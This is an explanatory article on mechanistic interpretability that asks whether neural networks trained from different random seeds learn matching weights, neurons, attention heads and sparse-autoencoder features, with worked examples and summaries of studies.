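# Do independently trained neural networks learn the same features and algorithms?

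## What does it mean for two networks to have learned the same thing?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights. Its basic units, neurons, are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products, usually adds a constant, and passes the total through a simple fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation. A common choice for the fixed function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

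Training starts from random weights, so two networks with the same design and training data end up with different weights. How much else differs is an open question in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs. Some evidence points to features and algorithms that many networks share, and some to solutions specific to each network. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers compare different things.

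### What training does and what the seed fixes

At each step of training, the network processes a small batch of examples, a loss function scores how wrong the outputs are, and the training procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that should lower the loss. This repeats with the next batch. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) describes training as one update rule applied repeatedly, beginning with the starting weights. Each step includes some randomness from the assignment of examples to batches, any random alteration of the data, and small irregularities in the hardware.

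Most of that randomness comes from a generator that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed always yields the same sequence of random numbers, so it fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. Some researchers use a separate seed for each. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained three sets of five language models. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Either source of randomness alone therefore produced nearly as much variation between runs as both together.

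Very little randomness is needed to make two training runs diverge. Kwok and colleagues copied a network during training, disturbed one copy, and then trained both on identical batches with all other randomness removed. Changing a single weight early in training reliably led the two copies to different end points, but the same change later in training did not.

Two networks are independently trained if they start from separate random weights and neither receives weights from the other. Most comparisons in this field use collections of such networks. *PolyPythias* (2025), for instance, provides language models of five sizes, with ten seeds at each size.

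### Features, circuits and representations

A list of weights is hard to interpret, so researchers describe networks in intermediate terms. Much of the vocabulary comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay that draws its examples from the image classifier InceptionV1. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. For example, some neurons in InceptionV1 each respond to curved edges at one orientation, and a family of these neurons together covers the full circle of orientations.

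A feature doesn't always have its own neuron. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Elsewhere in the network, a neuron that detects cars feeds into a layer where the car feature is spread over many neurons, most of which mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues therefore treat features as directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. A single neuron is the simplest case.

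A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them that together carry out a computation. The car neuron is the end of a small circuit. Its weights link it to window detectors in the upper part of the image patch it covers and to wheel detectors in the lower part.

A representation is the pattern of activations that a network assigns to each input. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, describes a layer's representation as a table with one row for each input and one column for each neuron. Comparing two representations then means comparing two such tables made from the same inputs.

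### Why comparing weights number by number fails

Consider a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output:

f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x) + 5·ReLU(−x)

One neuron has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3. The other has an incoming weight of −1 and an outgoing weight of 5. The output is 6 for x = 1 and 10 for x = −2.

Swapping the two neurons, along with their weights, changes the list of weights from (2, −1, 3, 5) to (−1, 2, 5, 3). Every entry is different, but the function is the same, because the output is a sum and the order of its terms doesn't matter. Subtracting one list from the other would therefore wrongly suggest that the networks have little in common. Averaging the lists gives (0.5, 0.5, 4, 4), a network that outputs 4 for x = 1 and 0 for x = −2, which is not the function that the two original networks compute.

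Reordering a layer's neurons, together with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. This property is called permutation symmetry. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives this argument for a layer of any width. A layer of d neurons has d! equivalent orderings (d × (d − 1) × … × 1), which is already 3,628,800 for ten neurons.

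Other symmetries add to the problem, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues them for the common types of layer. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weight and halving its outgoing one leaves the output unchanged, since 1.5·ReLU(4x) equals 3·ReLU(2x) for every x. Unlike permutation symmetry, which holds for every activation function, this rescaling fails for some, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out. The attention layers of transformers, the design behind most language models, allow a wider range of changes. Two of their weight matrices act only through their product, so one can multiply the first by any invertible matrix and cancel the change in the second.

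A raw difference between two networks' weights is therefore no evidence that they learned different things. The symmetry doesn't show that they learned the same thing either, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether networks from different seeds differ only by a reordering.

### Six levels of comparison

Comparing the raw numbers is not enough, so researchers have to specify what counts as the same. Most of the work on this question falls into six levels, ordered roughly from strict to loose.

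| Level | What would count as a match |
|---|---|
| Weights after reordering | Some reordering of one network's neurons makes its weights agree with the other's. |
| Single neurons | Each neuron in one network has a partner in the other that responds to the same inputs. |
| Directions or subspaces | A combination of neurons in one network, or a small set of combinations, tracks the same property as a combination or set in the other. |
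| Geometry of the whole representation | Inputs that lie close together in one network's activations also lie close together in the other's, and likewise for inputs that lie far apart. |
| Algorithm | Both networks reach the answer by the same steps, even if different parts carry them out. |
| Behaviour | Both networks give the same outputs for the same inputs. |

Whether two networks match can depend on the level at which they are compared, as the small network above shows. Its two hidden neurons have activations (2, 0) for x = 1 and (0, 2) for x = −2. Suppose another network, with a hidden layer that allows negative values, has activations of about (1.41, 1.41) and (−1.41, 1.41) for the same two inputs, which is the original pattern rotated by 45 degrees. A search for matching neurons fails because neither of the new neurons behaves like either of the old ones. But adding the new activations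 and dividing by 1.41 gives 2 for the first input and 0 for the second, the same values as the first old neuron. The new network therefore has a direction that matches the old neuron, but the direction combines both of its neurons. The geometry also matches, because the distance between the activations for the two inputs is about 2.83 in both networks.

According to *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a 2026 paper, two language models trained from different random seeds usually have feature directions that disagree but can be aligned by a rotation. They have therefore learned the same features only if the comparison allows for that rotation.

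Researchers disagree about which differences a similarity measure should ignore, and a high score is hard to interpret without knowing which ones it does ignore. Klabunde and colleagues classify measures by the changes that leave the score the same. From strictest to most lenient, the options include reordering the neurons, rotating or reflecting the whole representation, and applying any invertible linear map, which can also stretch and skew it. The argument for ignoring all invertible linear maps is that the next layer could undo them, leaving the network's overall behavior unchanged. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) argues instead that a score should ignore rotation and overall scale but not linear maps in general. One reason is that if a layer has more neurons than there are test inputs, a suitable linear map can turn almost any representation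 into almost any other, so a measure that ignores such maps would give a perfect score to networks that may have nothing in common.

Comparing algorithms differs from comparing geometry because an algorithm is a sequence of operations, not a pattern of activations. Two networks could carry out the same operations on different features, or they could have similar representations and use them differently. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) cites work in which common similarity measures tracked the information that could be extracted from a layer more closely than the information the network used. To show that two networks learned the same algorithm, researchers generally have to examine the operations inside both.

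Behaviour is the easiest level to measure. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the probabilities that models from different seeds assign to each possible next word or word fragment. As Klabunde and colleagues explain, if two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification step accounts for the whole difference. But matching outputs don't show that the representations match, because different representations can lead to the same answers. The outputs may also match only because the test inputs are easy, and could differ on inputs unlike the training data.

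### The universality hypothesis

Olah and colleagues gave the standard formulation of the claim that networks converge: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". Later authors call this the universality hypothesis. It was one of three claims that Olah and colleagues labelled speculative. As evidence, they reported that four image classifiers of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50) all contained curve detectors, as well as neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of a boundary and coarse detail on the other. They had also seen low-level features recur in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual photographs of objects.

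They called this evidence anecdotal and said a proper test would identify the same features across several layers of many networks, then show that the same pattern of weights connects those features in each network. Correlated neurons would not be enough, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same photographs even though they are different features.

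The word "analogous" doesn't specify the level of comparison. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) splits the claim into two more precise versions. Strong universality holds that the same specific features and circuits arise in all networks trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that the networks' solutions share common principles, but that the features and circuits that implement them in any given network are partly arbitrary. In terms of the six levels, the strong version requires a match between neurons or directions and between the weights that connect them. The weak version can be true without any of these matches, provided that the networks use algorithms from the same family. In small networks trained to combine the elements of mathematical groups, Chughtai and colleagues found support only for the weak version.

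The weak form is testable only if researchers can describe the family of solutions and what would fall outside it, because a broad enough family would contain any solution. That is feasible for a small mathematical task and much harder for a language model. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* that nobody had yet systematically measured how strong the similarities between networks are, and that the choice between the strong and weak forms therefore remained unresolved.

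### Why the answer matters

If networks share their solutions, what researchers learn from one applies to others. Chughtai and colleagues note that findings from small networks, which people can analyse by hand, would then apply to the large ones in use, and Olah and colleagues imagine a "periodic table of visual features" that holds across models. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that shared solutions would also help theorists, because behaviour common to many systems should depend mainly on what those systems have in common, and so should be simpler to describe than any one of them. If networks do not share solutions, each may need its own study, and a circuit found in one may be an accident of its seed. Bali and colleagues give the example of a model trained on disease data, whose circuits researchers should not treat as an account of the disease until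 they reappear in models trained from other seeds. Opinions differ on how bad this would be. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, see little hope of finding common patterns across networks if universality and a related hypothesis about the shape of learned data are both false. Olah and colleagues thought that research on circuits could continue without universality, but that it would have to concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society "and hope they stop changing every year".

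Researchers who hold the program view see a trained network as software without its source code, and they try to reverse-engineer its algorithm from the weights, piece by piece. Those who hold the brain view see a network as an organ that grew without a designer, and they study each one as an individual, through observation and experiment.

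## Do networks from different seeds end up with matching weights and neurons?

Matching weights or individual neurons would be the most useful form of convergence for researchers who reverse-engineer networks, because a labelled diagram of one network would also fit the next. Networks from different seeds rarely match that closely. Reordering the neurons can bring two networks' weights close enough that their average works as a network, but in the language models researchers have compared, most neurons have no clear counterpart in models trained from other seeds.

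### Reordering and averaging weights

To undo permutation symmetry, researchers keep one network fixed and reorder the neurons in each layer of the other until the two match as closely as possible. Some methods pair neurons whose activations rise and fall together, while others pair neurons with similar weights. Matching by weights is difficult because reordering one layer also rearranges the incoming weights of the next, so the best order for each layer depends on the order of its neighbours.

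The small network from the previous section has incoming weights (2, −1) and outgoing weights (3, 5). It outputs 6 for x = 1 and 10 for x = −2. Suppose another training run ends with incoming weights (−1.2, 1.8) and outgoing weights (4, 3.4). That network computes nearly the same function, with outputs of 6.12 and 9.6. Averaging the two networks' weights directly gives incoming weights (0.4, 0.4) and outgoing weights (3.5, 4.2), with outputs of 3.08 and 0. If we swap the new network's two neurons before averaging, we get incoming weights (1.9, −1.1) and outgoing weights (3.2, 4.5). The outputs are then 6.08 and 9.9, close to those of both original networks.

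The average of two networks' weights is the midpoint of the straight line between them. If A and B are the two lists of weights, each point on the line is (1 − λ)A + λB for some λ from 0 to 1. Researchers measure the loss at points along this line. If the loss climbs well above that of the two trained networks, they say a barrier separates the networks. If it doesn't climb, the barrier is zero and both networks lie in the same basin, a connected region of weights with low loss.

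In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) built on a 2021 proposal by Entezari and colleagues that barriers between independently trained networks largely disappear once the neurons are in the right order. They introduced three algorithms for finding that order and tried them on several designs and datasets. For two ResNets, a standard design for image classifiers, trained on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, reordering reduced the barrier to zero. As far as they knew, nobody had shown this before. They argue that there is often nearly a single basin if all reorderings of a network count as the same network. But they also found that the result is related to the width of the network and the length of training, and they give a counterexample to the single-basin idea.

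To align more than two networks, the method in *Git Re-Basin* repeatedly reorders the neurons of one network at a time to fit the average of all the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) argues that this average may not lie in a basin, since averaging networks before aligning them usually ruins their accuracy. It proposes merging the networks in pairs and then merging the results in pairs, so that eight networks take three rounds. The averaging problem is specific to one procedure, so many networks could still share a basin, but successfully aligning pairs doesn't show that they do.

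A zero barrier is good evidence that two networks are compatible as wholes, because averaging their weights produces a network that still does the task. It is weaker evidence that their individual neurons match, because the loss is an average over many inputs, and neurons that contribute little to it can differ without raising it.

A barrier, on the other hand, doesn't prove that two networks learned different things. Two ReLU neurons can compute the same function with differently scaled weights (rescaling symmetry), and reordering neurons doesn't remove that difference. As an extreme example, a neuron with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 is equivalent to one with weights of 0.02 and 300, but a neuron with their average weights, 1.01 and 151.5, outputs about 153 for x = 1 instead of 6.

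### Matching neurons in image classifiers

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) was the first systematic attempt to find out which neurons recur across networks. Li and colleagues trained four image classifiers, similar in design to AlexNet, from different random starting weights. All four classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of the test photographs correctly. The researchers then recorded every neuron's activation on the same photographs and calculated its correlation with each neuron in the same layer of another network. A correlation of 1 means that two neurons' activations rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

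Li and colleagues paired each neuron with its best match in the other network, first allowing several neurons to share a match and then, in a stricter version, requiring every neuron to have its own. The two versions agreed for most neurons that had a strong partner, so many neurons in one network had a near copy in the other. But the share of neurons without any partner above a correlation of 0.5 rose steeply with depth, from 17% in the first layer to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three, before falling to 75% in the fifth. Using correlation as the measure seems to have mattered little. When Li and colleagues switched to mutual information, which also picks up nonlinear relationships, seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

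A neuron without a partner may represent something the other network never learned, or the other network may spread the same information over several neurons. Li and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which one network covers variations in human faces with six neurons and another uses five. At least one of the six then has no one-to-one partner, although both networks represent the same range of faces.

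To tell these cases apart, they tried to predict each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. On average, predicting one neuron took about five neurons from the other network in the first layer and between two and three in the second. Grouping neurons by these weights revealed small clusters with members from both networks, including two in which four neurons from each network spanned a similar four-dimensional subspace. Some features therefore have a single neuron in both networks, while others occupy a shared subspace that each network divides among its neurons differently.

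There is much less evidence for the deeper layers. Predictions there were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether the networks represented different things or the fitting procedure had failed. They also concluded that some features are rare, appearing in one network but not another. The percentages above come from a single pair of networks, so they don't show whether a feature appears in half of all runs or only once.

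In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and boundary neurons called high-low frequency detectors in classifiers of different design. This is a stronger form of recurrence than Li and colleagues tested, because changing the design is a bigger change than changing the seed. But Olah and colleagues searched for features they already recognised, whereas Li and colleagues scored every neuron in a layer, including those nobody could name. A few features can recur reliably even when many neurons have no match.

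The two studies also use different standards for a match. Suppose one network has curve detectors tuned to 0, 30 and 60 degrees and another has them tuned to 15, 45 and 75 degrees. A researcher looking for curve detectors would find the same family in both, but would find only approximate matches when looking for highly correlated pairs.

### Universal neurons in language models

Language models have far more neurons and take tokens (words or fragments of words) as input. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT2-small models trained from different seeds, and did the same with five GPT2-medium models. They also ran a supporting experiment on Pythia-160M, a model from another family. They changed only the seed because that seemed the smallest possible change, so the agreement they found should be a rough upper limit for models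 that also differ in other ways. They recorded activations on 100 million tokens and searched every layer of the other models for each neuron's best match.

With tens of thousands of candidates, some neuron will correlate fairly well with almost anything. Gurnee and colleagues therefore calculated a baseline by multiplying each layer's activations in the other model by a random matrix, which is roughly a random rotation. The rotated layer holds much the same information, but its individual entries no longer correspond to neurons. The score for a neuron, its excess correlation, is an average over the four other models:

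excess correlation = average of (best correlation with a real neuron − best correlation with a rotated one)

They called a neuron universal if this score exceeded 0.5. A neuron with an average best correlation of 0.8 and a baseline of 0.2 scores 0.6 and passes. With the same best correlation and a baseline of 0.4, it fails, because rotated mixtures of neurons correlate with it half as strongly as the best single neurons do. A high score therefore requires both that the feature recurs in the other models and that single neurons carry it there.

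Few neurons passed the 0.5 threshold. The share was about 1.3% in GPT2-medium (1,253 of 98,304), similar in Pythia-160M, and 4.16% in GPT2-small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary, and a different one would change these percentages.

A neuron's best correlation varied little across the other four models. In GPT2-medium, it was on average only 0.049 higher in the model with the closest match than in the one with the weakest, and for universal neurons the gap was 0.105. A neuron with a good match in one model therefore tended to have one in all of them. This adds to Li and colleagues' result by suggesting that most neurons are either common to all seeds or specific to one, with few in between.

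Most of the universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues examined had a clear interpretation. Neurons in the largest group each respond to one particular word or part of a word, and are mainly in the first two layers. This group includes neurons for 18 of the 26 letters, which respond most to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. Other universal neurons respond to the previous token (whether it contains a comma, for example), to a token's position in the text, to grammatical properties such as negation or plurals, or to subjects such as medicine or places in Canada.

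In the later layers, nearly all the universal neurons act directly on the prediction. Some raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050. Others lower the probability of such a set, or raise the probability of one part of the vocabulary while lowering that of the rest. Gurnee and colleagues also looked at where all neurons of this type occur, including those without matches in other models. All five GPT2-medium models show the same pattern, even though most of their neurons don't match. Neurons that promote tokens become common after the halfway point, and neurons that suppress tokens outnumber them at the very end.

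Researchers found two more roles by studying the weights of individual models. A pair of neurons near the end of GPT2-medium controls how confident the model's predictions are. One of them writes a large value in a direction that has almost no direct effect on the output. The final normalisation step then shrinks everything else, which makes the predictions less certain but leaves the order of the likely next tokens mostly unchanged. The other neuron has the opposite effect, and GPT2-small contains a similar pair. In the second role, neurons effectively switch off parts of the attention layers. Both mechanisms are well described, but the evidence that they recur across seeds is weaker than for the word and letter neurons.

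Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the same public set of five GPT2-small models through training. The share of universal neurons grew from 4.74% a quarter of the way through to 5.71% three quarters of the way through. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 4.16%, because Nandan and colleagues scored each pair of models separately. The share also depends heavily on the threshold. At the three-quarter point, a threshold of 0.4 gives 11.33% and a threshold of 0.6 gives 2.41%. More than 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, so the match isn't a temporary stage of training.

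The same paper reports that universal neurons matter far more than their number suggests. Setting their outputs to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, most of all in the first layer, while removing all the non-universal neurons changed them very little. Taken literally, this would mean that about 94% of the neurons are close to dispensable. That is surprising, because these layers hold much of a model's capacity, and it needs independent confirmation. The narrower finding that removing universal neurons does damage is easier to accept, because Gurnee and colleagues had already found that these neurons tend to have large weights. Training penalises large weights, so they persist only where they help.

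Gurnee and colleagues leave open how the share of universal neurons changes with model size. GPT2-medium has a smaller share than GPT2-small, which could mean that larger models match less. But Pythia-160M, which is much closer in size to GPT2-small, also has a smaller share than GPT2-small. They conclude more firmly that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. This view has also led researchers to look for shared directions with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few learned directions.

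### Attention heads: the same kind in different places

Attention heads are larger components than neurons. For each token, a head divides its attention among that token and the earlier ones, and copies information from each in proportion to its share. The best-known kind of head that recurs across networks is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. Suppose a text contains "the cat" and later "the" again. A previous-token head in an earlier layer has added to "cat" the information that "the" came before it. At the second "the", the induction head uses this information to attend to "cat" and raises the probability that "cat" comes next.

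*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) reviews research reporting that induction heads appear in models of many sizes, form at similar points in training and tend to lie at similar relative depths. Trott suggests that they recur reliably because tracking earlier sequences is a simple and direct way to improve next-token prediction. Induction heads are therefore a favourable case for universality, and other kinds of head may not recur as reliably.

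Two models can have the same kind of attention head in different positions, but not every difference in position matters. The heads in a layer work in parallel and the model adds up their outputs, so their numbering is as arbitrary as the order of neurons. If the induction head is number 1 in one model and number 6 in the same layer of another, reordering the heads may remove the difference. But layers work in sequence, so moving a head to another layer generally changes what the model computes.

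Both the arbitrary and the real differences appear in the four models that Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied. The models have 3 million parameters and two layers of eight heads each, and they differ in their initial weights and the order of their data. An earlier study had identified the heads involved in continuing repeated sequences. With the heads in each layer numbered from 0 to 7, they are:

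| Seed | Previous-token heads (first layer) | Current-token head (first layer) | Induction heads (second layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 4 | 5 | 6 and 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 and 3 | 6 | 1 and 3 |

Every seed produced all three kinds of head. The heads' positions within each layer vary, as expected, because their order is arbitrary. Seeds 1 and 4 also use two induction heads while seeds 2 and 3 use one, a difference that reordering cannot remove. Every induction head is in the second layer, which is weak evidence of convergence because an induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer and these models have only two layers.

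Wang and colleagues' own method compares how whole models are organised. They make small random changes to the weights of one head, favouring changes that keep the overall loss low, and record how the loss on each token varies with the overall loss. Repeating this for all 16 heads gives each token 16 numbers. A plotting method called UMAP then maps the tokens, placing those with similar numbers close together. The maps from the four seeds look very similar. Word beginnings, word endings and repeated sequences occupy corresponding regions, and a fin-shaped group of tokens that follow runs of spaces sticks out from each map. The fin developed differently across seeds, breaking away from the main body during training in seeds 1 and 2 but not in seeds 3 and 4.

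This is evidence that the models share an overall organisation but differ in which head does what, though the maps were compared largely by eye. In seed 1, a single axis accounts for about 95% of the variation in the 16 numbers, and along that axis the numbers for all the heads rise and fall together. Some of the similarity between maps could come from this one pattern, which would make it weak evidence about how each model divides work among its heads.

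Trott compared more models on a simpler property, the share of attention that a head gives to the previous token. The models came from the PolyPythias collection, with nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At all four sizes, a head that specialised in attending to the previous token emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. Trott also tracked the highest share reached by any head at each checkpoint. The resulting curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between two seeds of the same size.

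That number is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two curves that stay low and then rise at about the same time will correlate strongly. Even models of different sizes reached 0.95. The shared timing is still informative, since the measure doesn't force the rise to happen at the same step in every run.

The position of the specialised heads was much less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter models, they tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Trott identified these heads only by where they attend and did not test what they contribute to the prediction, so the study gives stronger evidence of a shared attention pattern than of a shared function.

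Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found the same split with a more demanding task. They studied ambiguous nouns, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", and looked for attention heads that attend from the noun to the word that clarifies its meaning. They also measured how well each model's representations of the noun predicted people's judgements of whether two uses had related meanings. In all nine seeds of Pythia-14M, attention to the clarifying word changed most between training steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the match with human judgements changed sharply at similar points in every seed. But the head that attended most to that word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and layer 4 in the rest.

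These two results are not fully independent. The clarifying word always comes directly before the noun in the original sentences, so a head that attends to the previous token would score well. Rivière and Trott checked this in the main Pythia-14M model by inserting a phrase, as in "friendly sort of lamb". One of the two leading heads then gave most of its attention to "of", while the other still attended to "friendly". Some of the layer 3 and layer 4 heads may therefore be the same in both studies.

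Rivière and Trott also disabled heads to test their function directly. In the main Pythia-14M model, disabling the two leading heads weakened the match with human judgements more than disabling two other heads in the same layer did. They did not repeat this test across the nine seeds, so for those models the only evidence that heads in different layers do the same job is that their attention patterns and timing are similar.

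The largest model in any of these comparisons of neurons and heads has 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, partly because developers seldom release several seeds of the same model, as Trott acknowledges. Results from small models may not hold for larger ones, and the limited evidence is mixed. In Trott's data, the timing of previous-token attention agreed more closely between larger models. But when Rivière and Trott disabled heads in Pythia-410M, the effect was about 30 times smaller than in Pythia-14M, possibly because the larger model has 16 times as many heads and their functions overlap. With that much overlap, quite different heads could do the same job in different seeds, and the models could still perform equally well.

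## Do sparse autoencoders find the same features on every run?

Few neurons in language models have close counterparts in models trained from other random seeds, but the models may still represent the same features. Many neurons are polysemantic (they respond to several unrelated properties), and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) suggests that this may have hidden features the models share.

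The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature is a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. To find these directions, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes the activations h of one layer of a finished model and tries to rebuild them from a small number of parts. Its encoder turns h into a list z, which is usually much longer than h but has few entries above zero. Its decoder turns z back into an approximation of h, written ĥ:

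z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets most entries of z to zero, and the rest are positive. Each column of the matrix W_dec is a direction in the model's activation space, so ĥ is a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by its entry in z, plus the constant b_dec. The full set of directions is called the dictionary. Researchers call each entry of z, together with its direction, a feature, and label it by looking at the texts that activate it.

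Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce a loss:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α·R(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises activity in z, and α sets the penalty's weight. In the standard design, σ is the ReLU and R(z) is the sum of the entries of z, called an L1 penalty. A TopK SAE doesn't need this penalty because it keeps only the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero.

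An SAE also starts from random weights, so it has a seed of its own, separate from the seed of the model it analyses. This makes it easy to confuse three experiments:

- **Two SAEs with different seeds on one model.** Any disagreement comes from the SAEs, because the model is the same.
- **SAEs on two models that differ only in seed.** This tests whether the models share features, but the SAEs add disagreement of their own.
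- **SAEs on models of different design.** This tests a broader form of universality, with the same complication.

Only the last two bear directly on whether models agree, but most of the detailed evidence comes from SAEs trained on a single model. Direct comparisons of twin models are rare. The nearest example cited in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) is a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues, which compared individual SAE features in two small one-layer models and found features that responded to the same concepts in both. The single-model experiments still matter because they show how much disagreement to expect between SAEs trained on the same model.

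### How researchers match two dictionaries

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers have to pair up the features of two dictionaries before comparing them. They usually measure how alike two features are by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

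The algorithm maximizes the total cosine across all pairs, so its result can differ from repeatedly taking the closest pair. Suppose one SAE has directions at 35 and 90 degrees in a plane, and another has directions at 0 and 60 degrees. The closest pair is 35 and 60, with a cosine of 0.91, but matching them leaves 90 and 0, whose cosine is 0. Pairing 35 with 0 and 90 with 60 gives cosines of 0.82 and 0.87, which have a higher total, so the algorithm returns that pairing.

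Most studies count two features as a match if the cosine between their directions is at least 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees or less. This standard is demanding in a space with thousands of dimensions, though it would be loose in a plane. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√n. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3 8B's layers, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. Even the closest of 131,072 random directions to a given direction would usually have a cosine of only about 0.07 with it. Random directions therefore almost never match, but matched features can still point in noticeably different directions.

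### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their initial weights differed. They matched the features of the two SAEs twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each matching. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. The figure was 30% for a larger dictionary trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B.

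Other researchers have found much more agreement in smaller dictionaries. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used only 15 features to sort a reasoning model's sentences into types of reasoning step. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs of several sizes on the output of a Gemini embedding model, which turns a whole text into one list of numbers.

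| Study | Dictionary size | What the SAE analysed | Share matched across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | 15 | Sentences in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model | 93.3% |
| Peng and colleagues | 512 | Text embeddings | 91.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | 4,096 | Text embeddings | 87.0% |
| Peng and colleagues | 32,768 | Text embeddings | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose | 32,768 | A layer of Pythia-160M | 42% |
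| Paulo and Belrose | about 131,000 | A layer of Llama 3 8B | 30% |

The rows are not fully comparable, because Peng and colleagues compared only decoder directions, which is an easier test than requiring the encoder and decoder to agree, and because text embeddings differ from the activations inside a model. But dictionary size does matter. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap with a larger dictionary on the same layer of Pythia-160M.

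In Peng and colleagues' data, larger dictionaries found more reproducible features, even though their share of all features fell. The number of matches rose from 470 to 3,564 and then to 17,856 as the dictionary grew, but the number of features without a match grew even more.

Overlap also depends on training. Paulo and Belrose found that it increased with longer training and decreased when a TopK SAE could use more features at once. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. In one set of SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, training on 5 million tokens gave a reconstruction close to the reference's, but only 2% of the features matched under a strict test. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct the same activations about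 equally well from mostly different features.

Many of the features that fail to recur still look meaningful. One feature in Paulo and Belrose's study responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the two had an average cosine of only 0.10. *BehaviorBox* (2025) hypothesizes that different runs find partly different but equally correct sets of features, so researchers could combine the sets. That might take many runs, because when Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each still had no match in any of the other eight.

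### Unstable features in reproducible subspaces

Comparing two SAEs can't show whether an unmatched feature is rare or unique to one run. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2. The data and its order were the same every time. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7:

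reappearance rate = number of other SAEs with a match / 95

On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few features were near that average. About 52% were stable, which Gerasimov and colleagues defined as reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs. About 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The matching method allows several features to share a match, but requiring one-to-one matches made almost no difference.

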